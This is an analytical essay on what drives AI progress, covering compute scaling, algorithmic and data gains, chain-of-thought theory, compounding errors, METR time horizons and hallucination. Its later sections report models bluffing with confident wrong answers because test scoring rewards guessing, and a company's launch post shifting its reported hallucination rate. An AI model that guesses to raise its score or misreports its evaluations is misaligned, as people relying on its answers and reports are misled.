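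Reinforcement learning was cheap to scale up at first because developers had spent so little on it. If it costs 1% as much as pretraining, using ten times more raises the total cost of training from 1.01 to 1.10 times the cost of pretraining. If it costs as much as pretraining, the same increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times. Ord thought that xAI's spending on reinforcement learning had caught up with its spending on pretraining with Grok 4 in July 2025, and that other companies were close behind. He concluded that cheap gains from reinforcement learning were nearly over, and that future progress would depend more on letting models run for longer on each question. Companies pay for that extra running time every time someone asks a question, whereas they pay for training once.

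Ord also thought that pretraining had stalled, partly because GPT-4.5 had disappointed people despite using about ten times as much compute as GPT-4. One critic replied that GPT-4.5 had scored about ten times as high as GPT-4 on SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix problems in real software. Ord answered that this was one benchmark, and that the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 had impressed people far more.

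Ord expected all this to delay AGI, but so far there is little sign of a delay. Models went from about 40% on FrontierMath at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. The slopes could still be right, because they describe how much ability extra compute adds when the method stays the same, and developers may have used the larger amounts of compute required or found better methods. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* guesses that better methods and data reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability by about ten times a year. If that applied to Ord's example, an improvement that needs 10,000 times more compute today would, in four years, need no more than the original run used.

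A percentage score in a school competition is also a poor measure of what a company gets for its money. Forethought raises this objection to its own argument. The last few points of accuracy may let a model work without someone checking every answer, and could be worth much more than all the earlier ones.

### More compute or better methods?

Researchers measure improvements in methods by how much compute they save. If the old method needs 100 units to reach a certain score and the new one needs 25, the new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 4. "Effective compute" is this gain multiplied by the compute a developer actually uses.

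Forethought cites estimates that training compute grew about fourfold a year and that better methods had the effect of a further threefold increase, so effective compute grew about twelvefold a year. Because the two factors multiply, a natural way to divide the credit is by their logarithms, which gives compute about 56%. If methods improved tenfold a year instead, as Epoch AI guesses, compute's share drops to 38%.

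Both shares are very uncertain. Published estimates of the yearly gain from methods run from 1.1 to 300, and Epoch AI's own 80% range is 2 to 50. Developers rarely publish how much compute they used, and tests soon become too easy to track progress over long periods. Some of the statistical models also assume that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given time, which is false.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions had made training language models more efficient. An earlier study had estimated a 22,000-fold improvement between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team compared a small modern transformer with an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. Together, the changes they tested made training only 7.9 times more efficient. Adding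 published estimates for changes they couldn't test, such as better data, raised this to about 76 times, which left a factor of about 290 unexplained.

The explanation they propose is that the transformer's advantage grows with scale. They trained both designs at several sizes and found that the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to a typical large training budget of 2023 gave these gains:

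| Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 times |
| Chinchilla's balance of weights and text | 3.7 times |
| Everything else they included | 2.6 times |
| **All together** | **about 3,360 times** |

The first two changes, whose benefits depend on scale, account for 88% of the total, measured logarithmically. The transformer alone accounts for 72%.

The figure of 352 is much less certain than it looks. The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million weights, and Epoch AI points out that the researchers extrapolated their trend across about five orders of magnitude, so a small error in the slope would change the figure a lot. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that LSTMs might scale better if researchers tuned them as much as they have tuned transformers.

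If they are roughly right, though, the credit can't really be divided between compute and methods, because the transformer would have been a modest improvement at 2012 budgets, while developers without it at 2023 budgets would have needed hundreds of times more compute. The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that use a "mixture of experts", a design that runs only part of the network for each token. The efficiency of these models seems to grow by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary transformers, because the design always doubles efficiency over those.

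Their result also conflicts with two claims about the history. Genewein and colleagues attributed most of the gain in efficiency to many small improvements, but in this result most of it came from one change of architecture. Forethought argues that better algorithms only divide the computing power needed by a constant and that returns still diminish as steeply as before, but the transformer seems to have made them diminish less steeply.

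The move from LSTMs to transformers is the best historical evidence for the weak form of the missing-mechanism view. A transformer can look back directly at any earlier token, which an LSTM can't do, so by the convention introduced earlier the change was a new mechanism and not just a resource. LSTMs improved with scale, but transformers reached the same results with a small fraction of the compute, and their advantage grew as both became larger. Someone who said in 2016 that language models needed a new mechanism would have been right in practice. No one knows whether another design could improve on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM. Such a design might be hard to recognise, because it could look unimpressive in a small experiment.

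*Most algorithmic progress is data progress* argues that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for whatever gains compute doesn't explain, and that much of this progress comes from better training text. Patel and Han (2026) tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published recipe for building a model and one public collection of text, then trained small models using different combinations of recipe and text. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple-choice. By 2025, better text had made training 12 times more efficient, and better recipes had made it 3.7 times more efficient.

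The comparison probably underrates the recipes. As Patel and Han say, many design improvements are valuable because they stop very large training runs from breaking down, a benefit that small experiments can't detect. Small models may also benefit more from carefully selected text because they have less room to store rubbish. Gundlach and colleagues estimate from published comparisons that the gain from data is at most about threefold. Still, any gain from better text favours the resource-limit view, because the network and its learning rule haven't changed.

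### Is reasoning training more scale or a new mechanism?

Reasoning models are the hardest case to classify, because the network underneath is still a transformer. According to Epoch AI, early reasoning models gained about as much on science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times more training compute. In Ord's analysis of o1, reinforcement learning made the model somewhat better even when its chain of thought was no longer than before, but the model gained much more from being able to make good use of a chain about 30 times as long.

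Before reinforcement learning, a model could write 30 times as much text but got little benefit from it. The training therefore taught the model to do something new, and by the earlier convention that first step counts as a change of method. Further increases in the length of the chain count as added resources, and they bring steady gains each time compute is multiplied.

This supports some versions of the belief in scale more than others. Sutton recommended general methods that make good use of computation, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers is one such method. There is less support for the view, held by some in 2020, that larger GPTs would be enough with no change in how they were trained. Reasoning models also give little support to the view that the transformer itself was the obstacle, since the obstacle turned out to be partly in the training.

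Prominent people have described the same history in opposite ways. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and expected 2026 to begin a new age of research, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). Todd, by contrast, calls agents "the next stage of scaling". The two could disagree about what to call scaling even if they agreed about every experiment.

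### Scores and forecasts since 2025

Test scores have risen very fast. The best score on FrontierMath rose from 2% before o3 to 24% after it, and reached 94% by September 2026. Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert-level questions in many subjects. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025, the best model scored 8% on the full set. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with access to tools.

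Todd compared forecasts, including his own, with results, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* did the same for an earlier survey.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% (survey median) | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, end of 2025 | 60% (survey median) | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
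| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Work tasks done with AI assistance, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most, but he had not expected AI to score 97% on FrontierMath until 2030. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Todd says AI solved one in September 2026, which he had given only a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. The heads of AI companies made the best forecasts, though they were a little too optimistic. Todd thinks that someone who expected their six-month predictions to take six to 18 months would have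 done well.

Todd's conclusion that almost everyone underestimated AI is slightly too strong. Respondents to the survey that Epoch AI reviewed were almost exactly right about FrontierMath, and they expected more from 2025 than Todd later expected from 2026. Todd and most other forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

Todd gives two reasons why his forecasts were too cautious. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he set his forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also expected scores to rise by a fixed number of points. On the actual trend, a rise from 2% to 4% was as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a test on which models scored almost nothing could be only a few steps from being solved.

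These results refute the prediction that language models would level off at low scores on hard mathematics or expert questions, but they are much weaker evidence that compute caused the gains. The model that scored 94% differed from the one that scored 2% in its training text, its reinforcement learning and the length of its chains of thought, as well as in scale. The two scores on Humanity's Last Exam are even harder to compare, because tools let a model look up or calculate things it would otherwise have to know. Epoch AI also observes that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and it thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does.

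The clearest evidence that compute itself raises ability comes from OpenAI's o1. With the weights and the test unchanged, using 100 times as much computation for each answer raised the model's score from about 20% to about 80%.

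## Do models fail because they have too few steps and too little memory?

o1's score rose when the same model had more computation for each answer, so at least some of its failures came from stopping too soon. The writer porby had predicted gains of this kind in 2022, two years before o1, in an essay explaining a median forecast of about 2030 for AGI.

porby's argument starts from two limits on a transformer such as GPT-3. It does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so in a single call it can't carry out a procedure that needs more steps for larger problems. It also has no memory that it could learn to use from one call to the next, so on each call it has to work out afresh what the text so far means. porby's example of something these limits rule out was dividing one large whole number by another in a single call. Yet GPT-3 wrote stories, dialogue and working code, which led porby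 to ask whether the intelligence we care about could be "algorithmically simpler than integer division". If so much had come from such a restricted design, much more should follow once developers relaxed the restrictions, above all by getting models to write out their reasoning. porby thought that no other breakthrough might be needed.

One reader objected that the computation isn't fixed, because a transformer does more of it when the text is longer. porby replied that the argument assumed a context window of limited length. A longer text adds work that a transformer does in parallel, but the number of layers it runs in sequence stays the same.

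The forecast about written reasoning has held up very well, since reasoning models brought the largest gains of the following years. It missed only that developers would first have to teach models to use the extra steps. porby also expected a much more powerful design to replace the transformer, because its dominance looked like an accident of timing, but none has. If anything, this mistake strengthens the main argument, because progress needed less novelty than porby had assumed.

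The argument is good evidence that giving models more steps and memory would help, but it can't show that this would be enough, because some tasks may also require something else.

### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Theorists study the limit on steps by comparing transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least some set number of its inputs are 1. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of threshold gates can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input is, and a number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that a transformer that answers immediately can't solve anything outside TC⁰, assuming its internal numbers have only about as many digits as it takes to write down the text's length. *Transformers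 in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to far more precise numbers than any real model uses.

Merrill and Sabharwal trace the limit to parallelism, the feature that made transformers easy to scale. A transformer processes all the tokens of a training passage at once, and they suspect that any equally parallel design will have similar limits. They call this a potential weakness of scaling itself, but add that the restriction might make learning easier.

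porby's example turns out to be wrong, because division is in TC⁰. *Iterated multiplication in VTC⁰* (2020) traces the proof to Beame, Cook and Hoover, who linked division to the problem of multiplying many numbers together. Their method replaces each large number with its remainders after division by several small primes. With the primes 3, 5 and 7, for example, 17 becomes (2, 2, 3) and 4 becomes (1, 4, 4). Multiplying each pair and taking remainders again gives (2, 3, 5), which is the code for 68. No column depends on any other, so a circuit can work on all of them at once and convert the result back at the end.

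According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the proofs that transformers stay within TC⁰ rely on division being in TC⁰. The paper also proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve every problem in TC⁰ if its width can grow with the input's length. GPT-3 did fail at long division, as porby said, but its fixed number of layers doesn't explain why. It probably never learned a suitable method, and a network of fixed width would be too narrow for long enough numbers.

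A better example is tracking five objects as they change places. Suppose the letters A to E are in a row, and each instruction rearranges them by listing, for each position, which position its new letter comes from.

| Instruction | Row afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 2 1 3 4 5 | B A C D E |
| 1 3 2 4 5 | B C A D E |
| 5 2 3 4 1 | E C A D B |

Swapping the first two instructions would make the row after them C A B D E, so counting how often each instruction occurs isn't enough. The puzzle needs hardly any memory, since there are only 120 possible rows, but it does need steps, because each row depends on the one before. Li and colleagues use a theorem David Barrington proved in 1986, which shows that a circuit with a fixed number of layers could solve this puzzle for lists of any length only if TC⁰ were equal to a class called NC¹, in which the number of layers may grow with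 the logarithm of the input's length. Most computer scientists think the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it. With four letters or fewer, a fixed number of layers is enough.

This limit is much less strict for real models than it sounds. A solver can combine neighboring instructions in pairs, all at the same time, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. A list of 1,000 instructions takes 10 rounds, and a list of a million takes 20. Even if each round took four layers, GPT-3's 96 layers would be enough for 24 rounds, or more than 16 million instructions. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that their results apply only to large enough inputs. If a large model fails on a list of 50, the theorem doesn't explain the failure, and training is a more likely cause. The limit matters more for problems with no known shortcut like this, such as working out the output of an arbitrary circuit of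 logic gates.

### What writing out the steps adds

A model with a chain of thought can write down the row after every instruction, so each call has to apply only one instruction to the latest row. But each written token carries little information. With 100,000 possible tokens, each one can carry at most about 17 bits from the last layer of one call back to the first layer of the next.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much chains of different lengths add. A chain that grows with the logarithm of the input's length, about 10 tokens for an input of 1,000, adds little. A chain about as long as the input is enough for the letter puzzle and for any other task in which a system moves between a fixed number of states. If the chain's length can grow as any fixed power of the input's length, a transformer can solve exactly the problems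 in the class P, those that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The proof assumes a slightly modified transformer, and Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large model that many times would probably be impractical.

Li and colleagues tested the theory by training small transformers on the five-object puzzle. The models solved it with a chain of thought, but without one they were right about 20% of the time, no better than guessing a number from 1 to 5. The chain might have helped only by giving them more information during training, so the researchers also trained models to predict all the intermediate results without writing them down and reading them back. Those models still couldn't solve the puzzle well. Li and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment in which a model that wrote a row of dots before its answer did no better than one that answered immediately. So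 a chain of thought helps because of what the model writes in it.

This strongly supports porby's view that too few steps cause some failures. But a proof that some setting of the weights would solve a problem doesn't show that training will find that setting. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, studied whether a model that learns from short chains of thought can write correct longer ones. Using an idealised theory of learning, they proved that with a fixed vocabulary and the usual ways of marking position, this is guaranteed only for problems in TC⁰. Under these conditions, a chain of thought would not expand the class of problems that a model can reliably solve at longer lengths.

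Kraus and colleagues identify two obstacles: copying long strings that contain repeats, and finding the most recent of several values. They address these by giving every place in the problem its own label and recording changes instead of values. Suppose a variable starts at 0 and the notes read "0 to 1", "1 to 0", "0 to 1". There are two changes to 1 and one change away from it, so the value is now 1. The model can find this by counting, without looking for the latest entry. They proved that, with notes in this form and an unlimited supply of labels, a transformer can learn to imitate any computer program and carry on correctly at greater lengths. The new format also helped in practice, for small models trained from scratch and for existing ones with up to 70 billion weights.

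The remedy changes the notes and leaves the network unchanged, so it is more like teaching someone good bookkeeping than giving them a new ability. Still, allowing a model more steps may not be enough, because it also has to learn a way of taking notes that works on longer tasks.

### Small errors over long tasks

Even a model that can take enough steps has to get them right. If it gets each step right with probability p and a single mistake ruins the task, it will complete an n-step task with probability pⁿ. The longest task it can complete with probability s is therefore ln(s) / ln(p) steps long.

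| Accuracy per step | Steps at even odds | Steps at 80% reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising a model's accuracy on single steps from 99% to 99.9% makes the longest task it can feasibly complete ten times as long, although on a test of single steps progress seems to have nearly stopped. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that short tests understate what scale achieves. The formula also quantifies Forethought's point that the last few percentage points of accuracy may be worth more than all the earlier ones.

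The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues checked the first assumption with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model sees a list of common words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns even the best model, which had 32 billion weights, had made a mistake in more than half its runs. A constant accuracy of about 95% per turn would produce that failure rate, but the models started out almost perfect, so they must have become less accurate as they went on.

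To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones and varied how many were wrong. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower on turn 100 than on turn 1, so length alone lowers accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the number of wrong answers increased. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to write what fits the preceding text will tend to follow mistakes with more mistakes. In 2022, porby had described the same danger, that a wrong guess becomes part of the input and later calls build on it.

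Larger models kept the total correct for more turns, but their own mistakes affected them just as badly. Reasoning models did not have this problem, so a different kind of training fixed a weakness that more weights had not, although that training also gives the model more steps. Reasoning models could also carry out far more additions within one turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four without a chain of thought, while R1, the reasoning model based on it, managed more than 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. By the formula, a 50% chance of completing 432 steps requires 99.84% accuracy per step, and the same chance of completing 2,100 requires 99.97%, so a difference of about a tenth of a percentage point allowed a task nearly five times as long.

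### The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi

The best-known claim that reasoning models have a deeper limit comes from *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025). They gave models four kinds of puzzle that could be made gradually harder. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve swapping coloured checkers along a line and rearranging stacks of blocks.

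Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on puzzles of medium difficulty, but beyond a certain size both kinds failed almost every time. On the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves, and failed with eight, which take 255. As puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the models wrote less reasoning, although they were well below their length limit. Giving them the solution procedure made hardly any difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches might be running into fundamental barriers.

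Lawsen (2025) blamed the models' failures on the design of the experiment in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus. At about 10 tokens per move, the solution to Tower of Hanoi with 13 disks takes some 82,000 tokens, and the models could write only 64,000. Some had written that they were stopping to avoid a very long answer. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat for three, so no model could have solved those cases. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks, several models usually got it right in under 5,000 tokens.

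In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. But their main result doesn't depend on those cases. The models were already failing at eight disks, where the answer takes only about 2,500 tokens, and their first mistake typically came around move 40. Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the output limit and suggests that models misjudge how much they can write. Lawsen also admits running too few trials for firm statistics.

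Compounding error explains part of the collapse, but not why it is so steep. A model that solved five-disk puzzles 95% of the time would solve eight-disk puzzles about 66% of the time if its accuracy per move stayed the same. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning almost never contained a correct solution for eight disks or more, so either its accuracy per move fell as it went on or it stopped following the procedure. Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out compounding error by making R1 always choose its most probable token, and it still collapsed. That removes only the mistakes that come from random choice, because the model still makes a mistake whenever its most probable token is wrong.

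The failures on River Crossing are harder to explain by a shortage of steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed the version with three pairs, which needs only 11 moves. It typically went wrong after about four, although it could make around 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger versions of River Crossing are rare on the web, and that the model had therefore seen few examples. If so, it lacked a way to handle an unfamiliar puzzle. That was a fair criticism of models in early 2025, but it is weaker now that GPT-6 Astra has solved the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3.

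### A million moves without a mistake

Five months after the Apple paper, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, completed all 1,048,575 moves of the 20-disk puzzle with GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training. Their software made a separate call for each move. Each call gave the model a general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and asked for the next move and the resulting position. The calls left out the rest of the history, so the model's earlier mistakes couldn't mislead it.

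The software also asked for each move several times, until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If an answer is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the right one wins a vote with a required lead of k with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

At 99.9% accuracy and a lead of three votes, voting picks the wrong move about once in a billion moves, which gives a 99.9% chance of completing the whole puzzle. Without voting, the chance would be practically zero. The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, and they nearly were. In two runs over the same 10,000 moves, no move went wrong both times. The software also threw out answers that were very long or badly formatted, because those were more likely to be wrong.

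This is good evidence that the model could apply the rule at any point in the puzzle, and that a single long attempt fails because errors and text build up. It is much weaker evidence that the model could have solved the puzzle by itself, because Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, cut the task into single moves and decided what information to pass on. They say they were testing execution, not insight. Models do usually suggest the same strategy when nobody gives them one, and Lawsen's models could turn the solution into a program. But the Tower of Hanoi is easy to split up because a complete description of the position fits on one line. Nobody can describe a half-finished legal case or a large piece of software so briefly, and deciding what the next worker needs to know is a large part of the job.

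So the credit belongs to the whole system, and the model's share depends on who divided up the task. A model that divided up a new task, chose what to write down and checked the results would have the ability itself, just as an accountant who uses a spreadsheet can do accounts. Astra came closer to this when it wrote its own programming libraries during the ARC-AGI-3 games.

### From minutes to hours

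METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model should succeed half the time. The estimates come from more than a hundred software tasks. METR (2026) revised its tasks in January and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, and most results fell within the earlier margins of error. METR had previously found that horizons doubled every seven months, or slightly more than tripled every year. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the revised figures, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or doubling about every three and a half months. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. The spring 2026 figure of about three hours for Anthropic's Mythos uses the stricter standard of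 80% reliability.

METR's horizons reflect how well a model recovers from errors as well as how rarely it makes them. A tenfold longer horizon therefore need not mean a tenth as many mistakes, as it would in the table of compounding errors. A model that writes software can run its code, notice a fault and fix it. If it makes a mistake on 1% of steps and repairs nine out of ten of them, only 0.1% of steps do lasting damage, so it has a 50% chance of getting through 693 steps instead of 69. The horizons also don't separate accuracy or recovery from what the model knows.

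*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* isolates the effect of steps better by measuring what models can do without any chain of thought, using 43 benchmarks. GPT-5.5 reached 50% reliability on questions that take people about three minutes. This horizon has doubled roughly every year since 2019, and seven doublings would put the 2019 figure between one and two seconds. A single pass through the network has become much more capable, which readers might not expect from porby's emphasis on steps. But models that can write out their reasoning and use tools now have a horizon of several hours, and it has grown much faster. The two sets of tasks differ, so the ratio between the horizons is only a rough guide, but the choice of tasks probably doesn't explain a gap this large.

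The clearest evidence of a memory shortage is still the jump in Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score when software carried its reasoning from one request to the next. This concerns memory within one task, not whether a model can keep what it learns afterwards. A shortage of steps or working memory doesn't easily explain why Astra does much worse at office processes than at difficult mathematics, which also takes many steps and a lot of notes. 吴 blames this gap on the vague aims of office work, which also make such work harder to reward in training.

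## Do models fail because of what they are rewarded for?

Developers find it hard to turn a vague aim into a score. Astra may therefore do badly at office work because OpenAI had no good way to train it for that, even if the model could have learned it. This is claim (c), that incentives explain part of the shortfall. Those incentives include the training objective, the public tests developers want to do well on, and the skills customers will pay for.

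### Could one reward be enough?

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposed that every ability we associate with intelligence can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. For example, a squirrel whose only reward is food still needs perception to recognise good nuts, memory to find the ones it hid, and some social intelligence to mislead thieves.

Silver and colleagues' best evidence is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing. Earlier researchers had treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems, but AlphaZero learned all of them, and how to combine them, from that one signal. They think the choice of reward may hardly matter if the environment is rich enough. For example, an agent that earned a point for each round pebble it collected could earn more by understanding tides, making tools or founding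 a pebble-collecting company.

In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), Herbert Roitblat called the hypothesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and complained that it came with no specific evidence. The charge of vagueness is partly fair, because almost any behaviour maximises some reward if we can choose the reward afterwards. Silver and colleagues acknowledge this and make the stronger claim that intelligence would arise from many simple rewards not designed to produce it. AlphaZero supports this claim only for board games.

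Vamplew and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, objected to expressing reward as a single number. Intelligent agents have to balance conflicting aims, and a total can hide the conflict. If honesty and helpfulness are worth up to ten points each, a model that scores 2 for honesty and 10 for helpfulness gets the same total as one that scores 6 for both. Silver and colleagues answer that a single number can represent a weighted combination of aims, or a person's overall verdict. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out the conditions under which a single reward can express a goal. A third critique, *Reward is not enough* (2022), argued that reinforcement learning had proved itself only in "a limited class of applications". That class has since grown a great deal, because developers now use reinforcement learning to train models in mathematics, programming and tool use.

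A more serious gap here is between the behaviour that would earn the most reward and the behaviour a learner will find. Suppose an agent has ten possible actions at each step, and only one sequence of 20 actions leads to its first pebble. Acting at random, it would succeed about once in 10^20 attempts, and until then it would have no reward to learn from. Silver and colleagues don't guarantee how much experience an agent would need, and they allow that a good agent might use undiscovered algorithms. So someone can accept their hypothesis and still think a mechanism is missing. Language models get round the problem of finding a first reward because pretraining on human text makes them competent enough to succeed sometimes, and reinforcement learning can build on those successes.

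### Why guessing pays

In May 2025, OpenAI researcher Adam Kalai asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for his own birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. He tried three times and got three different dates, all wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces such falsehoods to incentives at two stages of training.

Pretraining, the first stage of training, rewards a model for matching the probabilities of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. Instead, it spreads its probability over many plausible dates and picks one when it generates text. Kalai and colleagues prove that the resulting error rate depends on how many facts appear only once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

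Further training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests discourage it. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, a model with probability p of being right averages p points per question by guessing and none by declining. Guessing therefore scores better on average, however small p is. Picking dates at random for 1,000 unknown birthdays would earn two or three points. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular tests and found that nine marked answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for admitting ignorance.

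They propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in each question. A right answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0, but a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which doesn't match its own formula.) The expected score from answering is then

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3.

At 90% confidence, answering raises a model's expected score by 0.6 points. At 60% it lowers the expected score by 0.6, and at 75% it makes no difference. The best policy under this rule is therefore to answer only when confidence is above 75%.

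*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes two other explanations of hallucination: a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid falsehoods on every possible input, and research showing that human raters prefer answers that agree with them. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that some hallucination is unavoidable and that scoring makes it worse. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program would never hallucinate if it answered only from a database and otherwise said "I don't know". Such a program would be nearly useless, but it shows that a system without an answer doesn't have to make one up.

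The evidence suggests that models can tell what they know, at least on simple questions. This counts against one possible argument for the missing-mechanism view, that models bluff because they lack this ability. After pretraining, GPT-4's confidence closely matched its accuracy on multiple-choice tests, and reinforcement learning made the match worse. Claim (c) needs an experiment that changes the reward but keeps the network the same, and *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports one. The model had to state its confidence along with its answer, and it lost marks in proportion to the square of the gap between that confidence and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Its confidence became much more accurate, and it answered correctly at least as often as before.

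### How often strong models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, measures guessing with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. The test's "hallucination rate" is how often a model that fails to answer a question correctly gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know. In autumn 2026 the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026) and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). The second article also gives rates of 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5.

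All these models are among the strongest in the world, so the wide spread suggests that bluffing is much more likely to result from how each company trains its models than to be an inevitable result of scale or of how developers build language models. Changes at OpenAI support this. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that OpenAI's rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra with no loss of accuracy. GPT-6.2 Astra is better overall than its predecessor but guesses more.

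Knowing more doesn't stop models from guessing either. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives Claude Fable 5.2 the highest accuracy, 79%, and an overall score of 67, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Fable therefore got about 12% of the questions wrong, more than half of the 21% it didn't answer correctly.

These comparisons can't show which part of the training made the difference, because the companies don't publish their methods. The rate also depends on the test, and OpenAI was evidently measuring something else. Its launch post gave GPT-6 Astra a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then 2% later the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026).

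Argon's caution also has a price. On an earlier version of AA-Omniscience, in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Argon answered 50% of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 15%, so it was wrong on about 7.5% of all questions. GPT-6 Astra answered 63% correctly and was wrong on about 19%. Which model did better depends on what a mistake costs:

| Cost of a wrong answer | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
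|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 63 | 50 |
| 1 point (the test's own rule) | 43 | 42 |
| 3 points (t = 0.75) | 6 | 28 |

The last row holds both models' answers fixed, although a model told about the penalty might decline to answer more often. A company that cared only about the first row would have trained its model to behave like Astra, while one whose customers were doctors would probably prefer Argon's behaviour.

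Scoring has begun to change. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the firm's overall index now gives a 10% weight to accuracy on this test and a 5% weight to not guessing. If GPT-6.2 Astra cut its guessing rate from 59% to 4%, it would gain almost three points on an index where the top models are a few points apart. Its score would still rise if its accuracy also fell by 20 points. If Kalai and colleagues are right, guessing should become rarer as developers respond to the new scoring.

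### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

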